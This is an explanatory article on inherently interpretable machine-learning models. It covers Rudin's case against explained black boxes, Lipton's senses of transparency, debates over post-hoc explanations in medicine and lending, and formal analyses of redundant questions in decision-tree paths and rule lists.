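# Are inherently interpretable models transparent to their users?

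## What does it mean to call a model inherently interpretable?

An inherently interpretable model is a machine-learning model whose structure itself explains its predictions. Standard examples are small decision trees, short lists of rules and simple weighted sums. Researchers recommend such models for medicine, criminal justice and finance because, in principle, a doctor, judge or loan officer can read how the model reached its answer. People used such models long before the term existed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) traces the practice to the linear regressions of Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet in the early nineteenth century, and dates the surge of research on interpretability to around 2015.

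*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) describes the internal logic of inherently interpretable models as "transparent and directly accessible to humans". Whether this is true for the people who use the models depends on what "transparent" and "accessible" mean, and researchers use both words in several ways.

### Models, features and black boxes

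A predictive model is a rule that uses known facts about a case, called features, to estimate something unknown, called the label. The most common way to build one is supervised learning, in which an algorithm works through many past cases whose labels are known and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the estimates are close to those labels.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, built a very small model of this kind for an experiment. They trained it on apartments sold on the Upper West Side of New York between 2013 and 2015, and it uses only two features:

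predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a 750-square-foot apartment with one bathroom, the formula gives $350,000 + $750,000 − $260,000 = $840,000. The apartment sold for $849,000. The model is not always this close, but it accounts for 82% of the variance in prices, and the whole formula fits on one line.

A black box is the opposite of an inherently interpretable model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes two kinds of black box, a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend and a function that its owner keeps secret. Deep neural networks are usually the first kind, because a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is the second kind, because its owner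 does not publish the formula. Publishing the formula would end the secrecy, but publication does not make an overly complex model understandable.

People who want to understand a black box usually use a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's predictions that a separate method produces after training. If a neural network had priced the apartment, an analyst could feed it many slightly altered versions of the apartment, record the prices it returned, and fit a small linear formula to them. LIME, a widely used explanation method, works roughly this way. The formula might value a bathroom at $300,000 for similar apartments. That figure would describe how the network behaves on those apartments, but the network itself need not contain it. The two-feature model needs no second formula, because the $350,000 on the page is the number the model multiplies by. An explanation is called faithful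 if it matches what the model computes, and Rudin argues for interpretable models largely on the grounds that they provide faithful explanations of themselves.

The line between reading a model and explaining it afterwards is not sharp. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives an example from linear regression. Multiplying each feature of an apartment by its weight, then subtracting the average of that product across all apartments, gives Shapley values, a way of dividing a prediction among its features that most textbooks classify as post-hoc explanation. The weights of a logistic regression, a standard "interpretable" model for yes-or-no outcomes, also have to be converted into odds ratios before they mean much to a reader.

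### Rudin's definition

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that interpretability cannot have an all-purpose definition because what helps a reader differs between fields. Her working definition of an interpretable model is one "constrained in model form" so that it is either useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the structure of the domain. For example, a model of property prices could be required never to predict a lower price as floor area rises. Another constraint is sparsity, which limits the model to a few features. Rudin justifies it by citing the psychological finding that people can handle only about seven items at once. Sparsity works well for tables of meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure, but poorly for photographs, because using only a handful of pixels would not make an image classifier easier to understand.

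Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned this idea into an optimisation problem. The training algorithm searches a class of models F for the model f that minimises

(1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

Here the zᵢ are the n training cases, and the loss measures how far off the model's estimates are. The penalty might count the features the model uses, and the constraint might limit a tree to five questions deep. The constant C sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a lower penalty. If C is zero and there is no constraint, this is ordinary training for accuracy.

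The designer must choose a penalty for the formula that tracks what readers find easy. Rudin and colleagues accept that a model which solves the problem "would not necessarily be sufficiently interpretable to use in practice". Their definition therefore describes how a model was made and what its designers were aiming for, but leaves open whether any given reader can follow the result. Molnar and colleagues require even less. They call a model inherently interpretable if its structure and parameters can be given a meaning, and they add that a user does not have to grasp the model as a whole.

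*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extends the label to Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters that routes much of its computation through a layer of named concepts. The paper calls a model inherently interpretable with respect to a particular kind of explanation. The quantities in the explanation must take part in the computation, predict what happens when someone alters them, have accurate descriptions in human language, and account for at least a stated share of the output. Madsen and colleagues "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". The same label can therefore apply to a court clerk's three-line rule list and an eight-billion-parameter network, so readers have good reason to ask what it guarantees in each case.

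### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant by it. To address this, Lipton split transparency into three properties, which apply to the whole model, its parts and its training procedure. The confusion persists in the definitions that Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026) collected from thirteen publications in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, where "transparency" can mean that a model is understandable by itself or merely that its owner is willing to disclose it.

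**Simulatability** is the degree to which a person can take the input and the parameters and work out the prediction in reasonable time. The two-feature price model is easy to simulate because its prediction takes only two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction. With eight features the arithmetic becomes tedious, and with several hundred almost nobody would attempt it, although the form of the model is the same. Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree may have thousands of branches but take only a dozen questions to reach a prediction, so a person could easily trace that prediction but could not survey the whole tree. He concluded that linear models, rule lists and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

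**Decomposability** means that each input, parameter and step of the model has a meaning of its own. In the price model, the formula adds $1,000 for each extra square foot when the number of bathrooms stays the same, and $350,000 for each extra bathroom when the area stays the same. But even this small model has a parameter that the arithmetic needs and that corresponds to nothing a buyer would recognise. Read literally, the $260,000 that the formula subtracts puts the price of an apartment with no floor area and no bathrooms at minus $260,000. The instructions to participants in the experiment simply called it an "adjustment factor".

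The parts that do have a meaning are also easy to misread. The $350,000 describes a pattern in past sales, so an owner who installed a second bathroom could not count on recovering that sum. The number also depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made an eight-feature version of the price model, ordinary training could have changed the weights for bathrooms and area, so they kept both at their old values by hand to make the two versions comparable.

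**Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. Linear regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error. If no feature duplicates the information in the others, there is provably exactly one best set of weights, and training will find it. Repeating the procedure on the same apartment sales would therefore produce the same formula, apart from the rounding the researchers did for readability. Training a deep network comes with no comparable guarantee. Algorithmic transparency matters to a developer who has to retrain a model on new data, but it is of little use to a buyer looking at one predicted price.

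A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear model with five hundred anonymous features is algorithmically transparent, but nobody can simulate it or interpret its parts. In a later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton therefore asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to settle on a specific definition first.

### The main families

*Sparse linear models* multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, as the price model does, and most of the weights are zero. A training technique called the lasso produces the zeros by penalising large weights. Scoring systems are similar but use small numbers of points, and doctors and courts use them partly because people can memorise them.

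A *decision tree* is a series of questions about the features, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. Each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. A *rule list* is an ordered set of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a case gives the prediction. Rudin's example predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

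*Additive models* replace each feature's single weight with a curve, called a shape function, and sum the values from the curves. An additive price model could add more to the predicted price for the first 500 square feet than for the next 500, which the linear formula cannot do. Some also include a few functions of feature pairs.

*Concept bottleneck models* are neural networks that first predict concepts people have named, then predict the label from those concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one to grade arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and joint space narrowing. A radiologist who sees that a predicted bone spur is only an image artefact can correct that value, and the model recomputes the grade. Researchers call such a correction an intervention.

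*Prototype networks* classify an image by comparing its parts with stored examples. In the network that Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018), each stored example, or prototype, corresponds to a patch of a training image. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes the last step, in which the network scores how similar the new image is to each prototype, weights the scores and sums them for each class.

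Unlike the other families, concept bottlenecks and prototype networks use an ordinary neural network to compute concepts or similarity scores from pixels, but a reader can follow the step from those concepts or scores to the prediction, at least when that step is a simple weighted sum. Rudin and colleagues distinguish models whose full calculations people can understand from models that people can understand only in part, and they generally prefer the first kind for tabular data.

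### Three separate questions

A model is transparent in a minimal sense when people can inspect its structure and parameters, whether or not anyone understands them. The price model meets this standard, but COMPAS does not. The standard is low, since a neural network with published parameters also meets it while remaining too complex to follow.

The price model's structure, as a reader would naturally understand it, matches what the model computes, because the formula is the computation. The match is less certain when a model has learned its own intermediate steps and somebody has named them. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The figure for its contribution to the output would be exactly right, but a person who trusted the label would still be misled. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable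 NLP Systems*, treat inherent interpretability as a claim that needs testing like any other. They point to attention mechanisms, which set how much weight each word receives in a language network. Some researchers had regarded these weights as readable by design, until later studies cast doubt on whether they reflected the network's reasoning.

*Does a particular person understand the model, and act better for it?* The answer depends on the person and their purpose. A regulator asking why a bank refused a loan, a data scientist looking for a fault and a manager making a business decision need different things from the same model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that user behaviour, not the modeller's intuition, should determine what counts as interpretable. They measure whether people can predict the model's output, whether they follow it when doing so is beneficial, and whether they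 notice when it is badly wrong. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a buyer might do the price model's arithmetic perfectly and never notice that the formula ignores bedrooms.

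## Is the choice between interpretable models and explained black boxes a false dichotomy?

An organisation that has to account for its model's predictions seems to have to choose between training a model that people can read and training whatever predicts best, then adding a post-hoc explanation. Rudin argues that these options differ in kind, and that organisations making high-stakes decisions should choose the first. Critics call this a false dichotomy, but they mean several different things by that. Some of their replies leave most of Rudin's argument intact.

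### Why Rudin thinks explanations of black boxes must be wrong

Rudin describes the usual explanation of a black box as a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the black box's predictions. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans and explains it with a short list of rules. If the rules gave the same answer as the network for every possible applicant, the bank could use them instead. So if the bank still needs the network, the rules must give a different answer for some applicants. Rudin concludes that explanations of black boxes "cannot have perfect fidelity".

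Errors in an explanation do more damage when no one can tell where they are. In Rudin's example, an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time. A person who does not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong has little reason to trust it in any particular case. An analyst can catch some of these errors by running the explanation and the black box on the same applicant and comparing the answers.

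That check fails when the two models give the same answer for different reasons. Rudin thinks this happened with COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's predictions. The linear model used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a formula that uses race can closely reproduce the predictions of a model that does not. COMPAS may not use race. Rudin would call formulas like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

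An inherently interpretable model avoids both kinds of error because its explanation is the computation itself. It must also predict well enough to be useful, and Rudin argues that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. On data from Broward County, Florida, her three-rule list for predicting arrests had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She suggests that this is because many different models often fit a dataset almost equally well, and a large and varied set of good models probably includes a simple one. She therefore proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

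In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about what a person learns from the explanation of a single prediction on tabular data. Someone who knows the general type of model and its answer for one loan applicant can rule out every model that would have answered differently. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows the remaining possibilities enough to restrict how the model could treat other applicants. They proved that several popular methods give uninformative explanations when the model may be arbitrarily complex. The same methods become informative when the model is simple in a suitable sense, for example when its output changes slowly as the features change.

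This result supports Rudin's distrust of explained black boxes, but it also applies to decision trees. Shapley values are informative about trees of limited depth but not about trees of unlimited depth, so how informative they are depends on the model's complexity rather than its family.

Madsen and colleagues argue more cautiously for building interpretability in. They accept that a post-hoc method can succeed, but argue that ordinary training does not guarantee this. That is easier to defend than the claim that explanations must be wrong. One common method blanks out a word and records how much the output changes. If the model's training included no blanked-out words, the change may only reflect its response to a strange input. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B on text with hidden words, so that a missing word is a normal input for it. Their approach also weakens the dichotomy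 a little, since the analyst performs the same operation on Steerling-8B as on an ordinary model and only the training differs.

### Interpretability as a matter of degree

Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates transparency from post-hoc explanation but adds that the division "is not absolute". Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, go further and place models on a "spectrum of opaqueness", where a model's position depends on the audience and the purpose. If "black box" means a model too complicated to understand, then whether a model is one depends on who is trying to understand it. A statistician may see at once what a logistic regression does, while the patient whose risk it estimates may see only a table of numbers.

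They also criticise Rudin's definition for relying on domain constraints. Engineers and medical experts can use those constraints to judge whether a model is trustworthy, but a patient without their training may gain nothing from them.

This criticism shows that models can't be sorted into readable and unreadable by family name. Rudin partly concedes this, since she describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to ones with only light constraints. But her argument about faithfulness still holds. People differ in how easily they can read a list of rules, but that doesn't affect whether the rules match the bank's neural network. A list of three rules is also much easier to read than a deep neural network, even if interpretability is a spectrum.

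Researchers still disagree about how sharply to separate interpretable models from explained black boxes. Garouani (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, keeps Rudin's word "chasm" for the gap between the two approaches and recommends replacing black boxes with interpretable hybrid models. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) instead treats built-in constraints and post-hoc analysis as two routes to interpretability. Under its definitions, a model that people can explain is generally also one they can interpret.

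### Transparent models that still need explaining

Another version of the reply accepts that some models are transparent and denies that transparency is enough. Sokol and Vogt express it with a formula from earlier work by Sokol and Flach:

Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Context)

Transparency is the information a person can get from the model. Context is the situation in which people use the model and what they already know. Reasoning is the work a person or an algorithm does on the information, given the context, to reach an understanding. The three terms are not meant for calculation.

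The apartment price model shows why the extra work matters. Suppose a seller asks why the model values a neighbour's apartment more highly than theirs, and the neighbour's has the same number of bathrooms and 100 more square feet. The formula does not state the answer, so somebody has to subtract one prediction from the other and find that the extra area accounts for the whole $100,000 difference. Even this small step takes some knowledge of how such formulas work.

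Sokol and Vogt's main example is a large decision tree. Anyone can inspect every question in it, but the whole tree is too big to understand at once. An algorithm can make it somewhat easier to understand by extracting the short rule that applies to one case. It can also compare two neighbouring endpoints of the tree. If one endpoint refuses applicants with debts above $5,000 and the next accepts otherwise similar applicants with smaller debts, the algorithm can report that a smaller debt would have changed the decision. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Both kinds of explanation are exactly right, and both are post-hoc by the usual definition because a separate procedure produces them after training.

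Sokol and Vogt conclude that the source of an explanation matters more than its timing. *Endogenous* explanations, such as the rule extracted from the tree, come directly from the model and use its own features, so they are truthful even if a separate algorithm extracts them. *Exogenous* explanations, such as the list of rules that the bank fitted to its neural network, come from a substitute model or describe the data in terms the original model doesn't use.

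Given this distinction, Rudin's argument fails if it covers every explanation produced after training. It assumes that an explanation is meant to stand in for the whole model. A statement about one applicant is not meant to do that, so it can be incomplete without being false, even when the model is a black box. An analyst can test a counterfactual explanation by lowering the debt on a refused application and running the neural network again. If the decision changes, the explanation is true.

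Rudin objects to counterfactual explanations on the grounds of usefulness, because the bank does not know which change would be easier for each refused applicant. One may find it easier to save money and another to find a better-paid job. Her case against substitute models is unaffected. Sokol and Vogt agree with her that post-hoc explanations of black boxes are unsuitable for high-stakes decisions, because nothing guarantees that they are truthful.

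Rudin had already allowed for transparent models that are too large to read. In an appendix she imagines a credit model that refuses a loan if any one of several conditions holds:

- the credit history is too short and there is at least one bad past trade
- there are at least four bad past trades
- there is at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades

The full model might contain hundreds of such lines and take several pages to print. But the bank needs to show a refused client only one line that applies, because that line is enough to refuse the client whatever the rest of their history.

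The client receives a short, exact reason but does not learn whether other lines also apply, so they could clear the recent delinquency and then be refused again for having four bad trades. A regulator who wants to know how the bank treats applicants in general still has to read several pages. A model can therefore be unreadable as a policy even when a single decision is easy to read, and researchers have measured how quickly trees and rule lists reach that point.

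### Explaining a model that people can already read

Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that the two approaches complement each other, because an interpretable model leaves many questions open. A reader cannot see from its formula which training cases influenced it most, and may not see which features matter most overall or what small change would reverse a prediction.

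The formula can also hide the shape of the data. Leblanc illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. All four produce nearly the same regression line, but they look very different when plotted. In one, the points follow a curve, so the straight line describes them badly. Someone who had only the line could not tell which dataset it came from.

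Fairness is a more practical example. A reader can confirm that a bank's model leaves out ethnicity, but other features, such as postcode, may still carry the same information. An analyst cannot tell from the formula alone whether the model treats groups differently, and has to compute statistics on its predictions.

Interpretable models improve explanations in return. A simple model needs less simplification, so its explanation can be closer to the truth. A reader can also check the explanation against the model. For example, TreeSHAP, a fast method for computing Shapley values for tree-based models, sometimes gives a non-zero value to a feature that has no influence on the prediction. A reader could notice that the feature never appears in a small tree, but would have to check a black box with another explanation method, which may have its own faults. Leblanc also cites evidence that methods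 for ranking features disagree less when a model has fewer features.

The argument persuasively counters the idea that a readable model makes explanation tools unnecessary, but it gives little support to using explained black boxes. Nearly all the benefits Leblanc lists come from explaining a model that is *already* interpretable, which is compatible with Rudin's advice to build one. Leblanc also leaves many of these benefits to be confirmed by future experiments.

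### The argument in medicine

Medicine is a hard test of the dichotomy because the most accurate models for reading medical images are usually deep neural networks. Grote (2023) argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that when a model's computation is hidden, developers cannot easily judge whether it will work in another hospital, and clinicians cannot tell when to overrule it. For instance, some networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest x-rays relied on text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

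A common remedy is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the prediction. A developer who saw the printed text highlighted would spot the problem. But the map doesn't show what the network detected in those parts. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same on one photograph of a dog. Grote also cites tests in which researchers scrambled the training labels or replaced a trained network with an untrained one, and often got much the same map.

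Some philosophers and doctors reject both of Rudin's options and would judge a model by its results, as doctors do with drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) takes this position and would base trust on rigorous validation and on studies of how a model affects shared decisions between doctors and patients. Grote agrees that testing is essential, but he doubts the comparison with drugs. The results of a drug trial often carry over to other patients, whereas a model can fail in another hospital in the same city because the staff use different cameras or label data differently. Clinicians also cannot tell from a model's good average performance whether to believe its prediction about a particular patient.

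Grote prefers interpretable models, with conditions. He doubts that regressions or decision trees can match deep networks on difficult images, so he mainly defends what he calls moderate interpretability, in which a deep network has some readable components. His case study is a network built by Barnett and colleagues, including Rudin, to classify breast lesions as benign or malignant. It compares each lesion with stored examples, and radiologists marked the relevant edges in some of the training images. Radiologists scored 0.91 and the network about 0.84 on a standard measure of how well a test separates the two classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Grote notes that it is unclear how well an unconstrained network would have scored, or whether clinicians make fewer mistakes with this one.

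Grote also admits that the boundary is "blurry" for such hybrids. A developer can build an attention map into the last layers of a network or add one afterwards, and Grote asks whether the choice affects how faithful the explanation is. Madsen and colleagues require the quantities in an explanation to take part in the computation. Only a built-in map meets this condition, since altering it can change the diagnosis. But meeting the condition is not enough to make an explanation faithful, as the dispute over attention weights in language networks showed. Grote's argument thus removes the sharp line between interpretable models and explained black boxes for medical images, but it leaves a preference for built-in structure that better evidence could overturn.

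Others defend post-hoc explanations. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's exact reasoning. An approximation can help clinicians understand how the model behaves, make more accurate decisions with it, and justify those decisions. In *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) defends their use in science, provided that researchers treat the explanations as approximations and test them rigorously.

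These defences expose a gap in Rudin's argument that explanations are not trustworthy because they are not perfectly faithful. People often rely on approximations when they know roughly how large the error is. With many post-hoc explanations, nobody knows how large the error is in a given case, and Oh's conditions address this problem. Experiments would have to show whether clinicians do better with such explanations, or with interpretable models.

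### Models that people could read but may not see

Both interpretable models and black boxes can be kept secret. Rudin notes that COMPAS, judging by its documentation, would be interpretable if its owner published it. The 2026 physics paper makes access part of the definition, and classes proprietary language models as neither interpretable nor explainable because users cannot access the models themselves. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, separate interpretability from transparency. They want lenders to use interpretable models and give every refused applicant a reason, while keeping the models secret.

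These aims conflict, because each accurate reason reveals part of the model. A competitor could submit thousands of invented applications, collect the reasons and build a copy. Zhong and colleagues worry that lenders who fear this will go back to black boxes with unfaithful explanations. Their solution works on models like Rudin's credit example, which refuses an applicant who matches any one rule. Suppose one rule refuses everybody with an income below $5,000. The lender tells a 19-year-old applicant that the reason was an income below $5,000 and an age of 20 or under. Everybody who fits that description would be refused, but the competitor does not learn that older applicants with the same income would be refused too. An algorithm picks the extra conditions so that each explanation covers as few people as possible.

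Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets, with attackers who could make 2,000 queries. In some tests, their explanations protected the model almost as well as giving no explanation. They also compared the explanations with the model's decisions on new applicants. LIME's explanations implied a refusal for about 20% of the applicants the model approved in one dataset, 16% in another and 3% in the third, while the padded explanations implied a refusal for none of them.

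Zhong and colleagues call the padded explanations completely faithful because the lender could split the income rule into one rule for people aged 20 or under and another for older people. The new model would make identical decisions, and the explanation would be one of its rules. But the original model does not use age in this decision. Rudin made the same complaint about ProPublica, that a formula can match a model's predictions while naming a feature the model does not use. A test that only compares predictions cannot detect this. The applicant could easily conclude, wrongly, that turning 21 would help. Zhong and colleagues recommend a notice that other reasons may exist, but it would not correct that mistake.

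A padded explanation also cannot show what a model leaves out. Rudin had argued that if COMPAS were transparent, judges could see that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime and allow for this themselves. An applicant who receives one padded rule from a lender can check the stated facts and appeal if they are wrong, but cannot look for what the model omits without seeing the whole model.

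## When does a decision tree or rule list stop being readable?

Decision trees have long been considered the easiest models to read. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "On interpretability, trees rate an A+" (quoted in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, 2025). This reputation rests mostly on the path, the series of questions and answers that leads from the top of the tree to one prediction. Most people can follow a short path, but as Lipton pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a tree with short paths can still be far too large to take in as a whole. A short path can also include questions that make no difference to the prediction.

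### How quickly a tree outgrows its paths

When every question has two answers, each new level of questions doubles the number of endpoints, or leaves. A full tree of depth d has d questions on every path, 2ᵈ leaves, and 2ᵈ − 1 questions in total.

| Depth | Questions on one path | Questions in the whole tree | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| 6 | 6 | 63 | 64 |
| 9 | 9 | 511 | 512 |
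| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,576 |

Researchers often compare such numbers with the seven-item limit on human memory that Rudin cites in favour of sparsity. The psychologist George Miller proposed the limit in 1956 as seven, plus or minus two. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) uses the same range, five to nine, as the limit on an explanation's length. By that standard, a full tree becomes too large at depth four, when it has fifteen questions. A single path stays within the limit down to depth nine, when the full tree has 511 questions.

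The comparison is rough, because someone following a path on paper considers only one question at a time. Memory matters more when a reader compares many branches, for example to find out whether a bank's tree treats older applicants more harshly than younger ones.

Most trees have fewer leaves than their depth allows, because training stops splitting a group of cases once another question would gain little. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, trained trees on dozens of public datasets. The trees they report from Interpretable AI, a training tool meant to produce readable trees, had between 2 and 64 leaves with the depth capped at six. Another tool, ITI, had no such cap, and one of its trees had a depth of 60 and 9,969 nodes, counting questions and leaves.

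Trees also grow large when their questions suit the problem badly. An ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed number. Suppose a bank approves everyone whose savings are greater than their debts. A tree can only approximate this simple rule with a series of questions, such as whether the debts are above $5,000 and then whether the savings are above $6,000, and a closer approximation needs more questions. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) calls this "shattering" a simple concept, and judges the resulting rules to be as uninformative to a person as the weights of a neural network. That judgment is a little harsh, because a reader could still follow the path for one applicant, but no path would include the direct comparison between savings and debts.

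Many users don't want to read a whole tree. *EUCA* (2021) asked lay people what explanations they wanted from AI systems. Some participants did not want to see even a two-level tree with two features on the first screen. One, who was looking at house prices, needed only "to indicate my own position" on the tree. The size of the tree hardly matters to such a user, as long as the path is a good explanation of the one prediction they care about.

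### A path with three questions too many

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, argue that it often is not. One of their examples is a small published tree that predicts whether player X has won a game of tic-tac-toe. It came from OSDT, a program by Hu, Rudin and Seltzer that searches for the best combination of accuracy and small size. The tree uses five yes-or-no features, each of which records whether X holds a particular square:

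- Does X hold the centre? If yes, predict a win.
- If no, does X hold the top left?
  - If yes, does X hold the bottom left? If yes, predict a win. If no, predict a win only if X holds the top right.
  - If no, does X hold the bottom right? If no, predict no win. If yes, does X hold the bottom left? If yes, predict a win. If no, predict a win only if X holds the top right.

Suppose X holds the top right and bottom right squares but none of the other three. The path for this board runs through all five questions and ends in a predicted win. Anyone explaining the prediction from the tree would naturally list all five answers.

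But the two corners alone determine the prediction. If X also held the centre, the tree would predict a win after the first question. If X didn't hold the centre, the tree would reach a question about the bottom left whether or not X held the top left, and both answers would lead to a win because X holds the two corners. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev checked all eight combinations of the other three squares, and the prediction was a win every time. Three of the five answers (60%) are therefore redundant, including the answer to the first question, which a user might well take for the most important one.

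For a case v with prediction c, a set S of its features is *sufficient* if every possible case x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S also gets the prediction c. S is *irreducible* if removing any one feature makes it no longer sufficient. The five answers on the path are sufficient, while the two corners are both sufficient and irreducible.

Working through all eight leaves shows that the tree is equivalent to a single rule, that X wins if it holds the centre or two corners on the same side of the board. This rule is hard to see from the tree's layout. A different tree could make the same predictions but start with the bottom-right and top-right squares, and it would then classify the example board in two questions. A path therefore reflects the order in which the training algorithm happened to arrange the questions, as well as the facts that the prediction depends on.

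This complicates Rudin's argument that an interpretable model provides a faithful explanation of itself. The path is faithful and, unlike ProPublica's formula for COMPAS, includes only features that the model certainly uses. But three of its five answers make no difference in this case, so a reader who takes every answer as a reason for the prediction will be wrong about those three.

Paths can also include features that don't affect the prediction in models with more at stake. Izza and colleagues examine a published tree that uses prior offences, age and juvenile crimes to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. For a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes, the path includes all three features and the tree predicts that the defendant will reoffend. The prediction would be the same if the defendant had juvenile crimes on record. A judge who read the path could easily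 think the clean juvenile record had affected the prediction.

### How common redundant questions are

Izza and colleagues proved that a path can have any number of redundant questions. Suppose a bank refuses every applicant who has at least one of m warning signs. A tree for this policy has to check the signs one after another. The path for an applicant who has only the last sign contains m questions, although that sign alone is enough for a refusal. Changing the order doesn't help because some sign must come last, so even the smallest possible tree for the policy has such a path.

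The proof shows how bad redundancy can get, but a person would probably understand this tree easily, because its pattern is regular enough to see at once that any single sign leads to a refusal. The tic-tac-toe tree is much smaller, but its redundancy is harder to spot because the same questions appear on different branches.

To find out how often this happens in practice, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev took the features on each path as the default explanation, then used a program to remove features until it could remove no more. They averaged the share of features removed across the cases in each dataset. The highest dataset average was about 60% for trees from Interpretable AI, higher for trees from ITI, and about 50% for rule lists from CN2, a well-known training algorithm. In some cases the program removed 80% or more of the features.

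These are the worst datasets, and the typical figures are lower. Izza and colleagues found that on average 32% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees contained a redundant feature, compared with 47% for ITI. The share varied widely between datasets. It was 86% in a tree trained to rate cars, but only 1% in one trained to recognise letters.

Even small trees can have redundant paths. Izza and colleagues list 24 example trees from textbooks and research papers, and each has at least one redundant path, including several trees with only three leaves. In the tic-tac-toe tree, six of the eight paths are redundant. They also mention published trees with paths that no case could follow, because the answers along them contradict each other.

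Long paths leave more room for redundancy. In the tree with 9,969 nodes, one path had 42 questions, but 10 to 14 features were enough to settle the prediction. Repeated questions may explain part of the gap, because trees from ITI often test the same feature several times on one path. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also examined a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease. Its longest paths have 19 questions, and on one that ended in a diagnosis of the disease, at least 10 were redundant. They found this by hand because they could not get the tree in a form their program could read. Experts can therefore find some redundant questions without a program, but busy cardiologists are unlikely to try.

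### Why rule lists are harder to read than they look

A rule list seems to avoid the problem, because the rule that fires appears to be a short and complete reason. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, argue that this can be an illusion. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives an example with six yes-or-no features. It is abstract, but it is easier to follow as a bank's policy, with letters for facts about an applicant:

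1. If A and C, approve.
2. Otherwise, if B, D and F, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if C but not A, approve.
4. Otherwise, if D and F, refuse.
5. Otherwise, if neither A nor C, approve.
6. Otherwise, if F, refuse.
7. Otherwise, approve.

If B, D and F are true of an applicant and the other three facts are false, rule 1 does not apply and rule 2 refuses the application. A correct explanation of the refusal has to include B, D and F, plus a fact that keeps rule 1 from applying, such as the absence of C. The obvious explanation, that the applicant has B, D and F, is wrong because rule 1 would approve an applicant who also had A and C.

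That gives four facts: B, D, F and no C. But B is redundant. Without it, rule 2 would not apply, rule 3 would not apply either because it requires C, and rule 4 would refuse the applicant because of D and F. The irreducible explanation is therefore D, F and no C. To find it, a reader has to check the rules after the one that fired as well as those before it.

The result also depends on which fact the reader uses to rule out rule 1. Someone who used the absence of A instead would still need B, because an applicant with C but neither A nor B could be approved under rule 3. That explanation has four facts and is also irreducible, so an irreducible explanation is not always the shortest.

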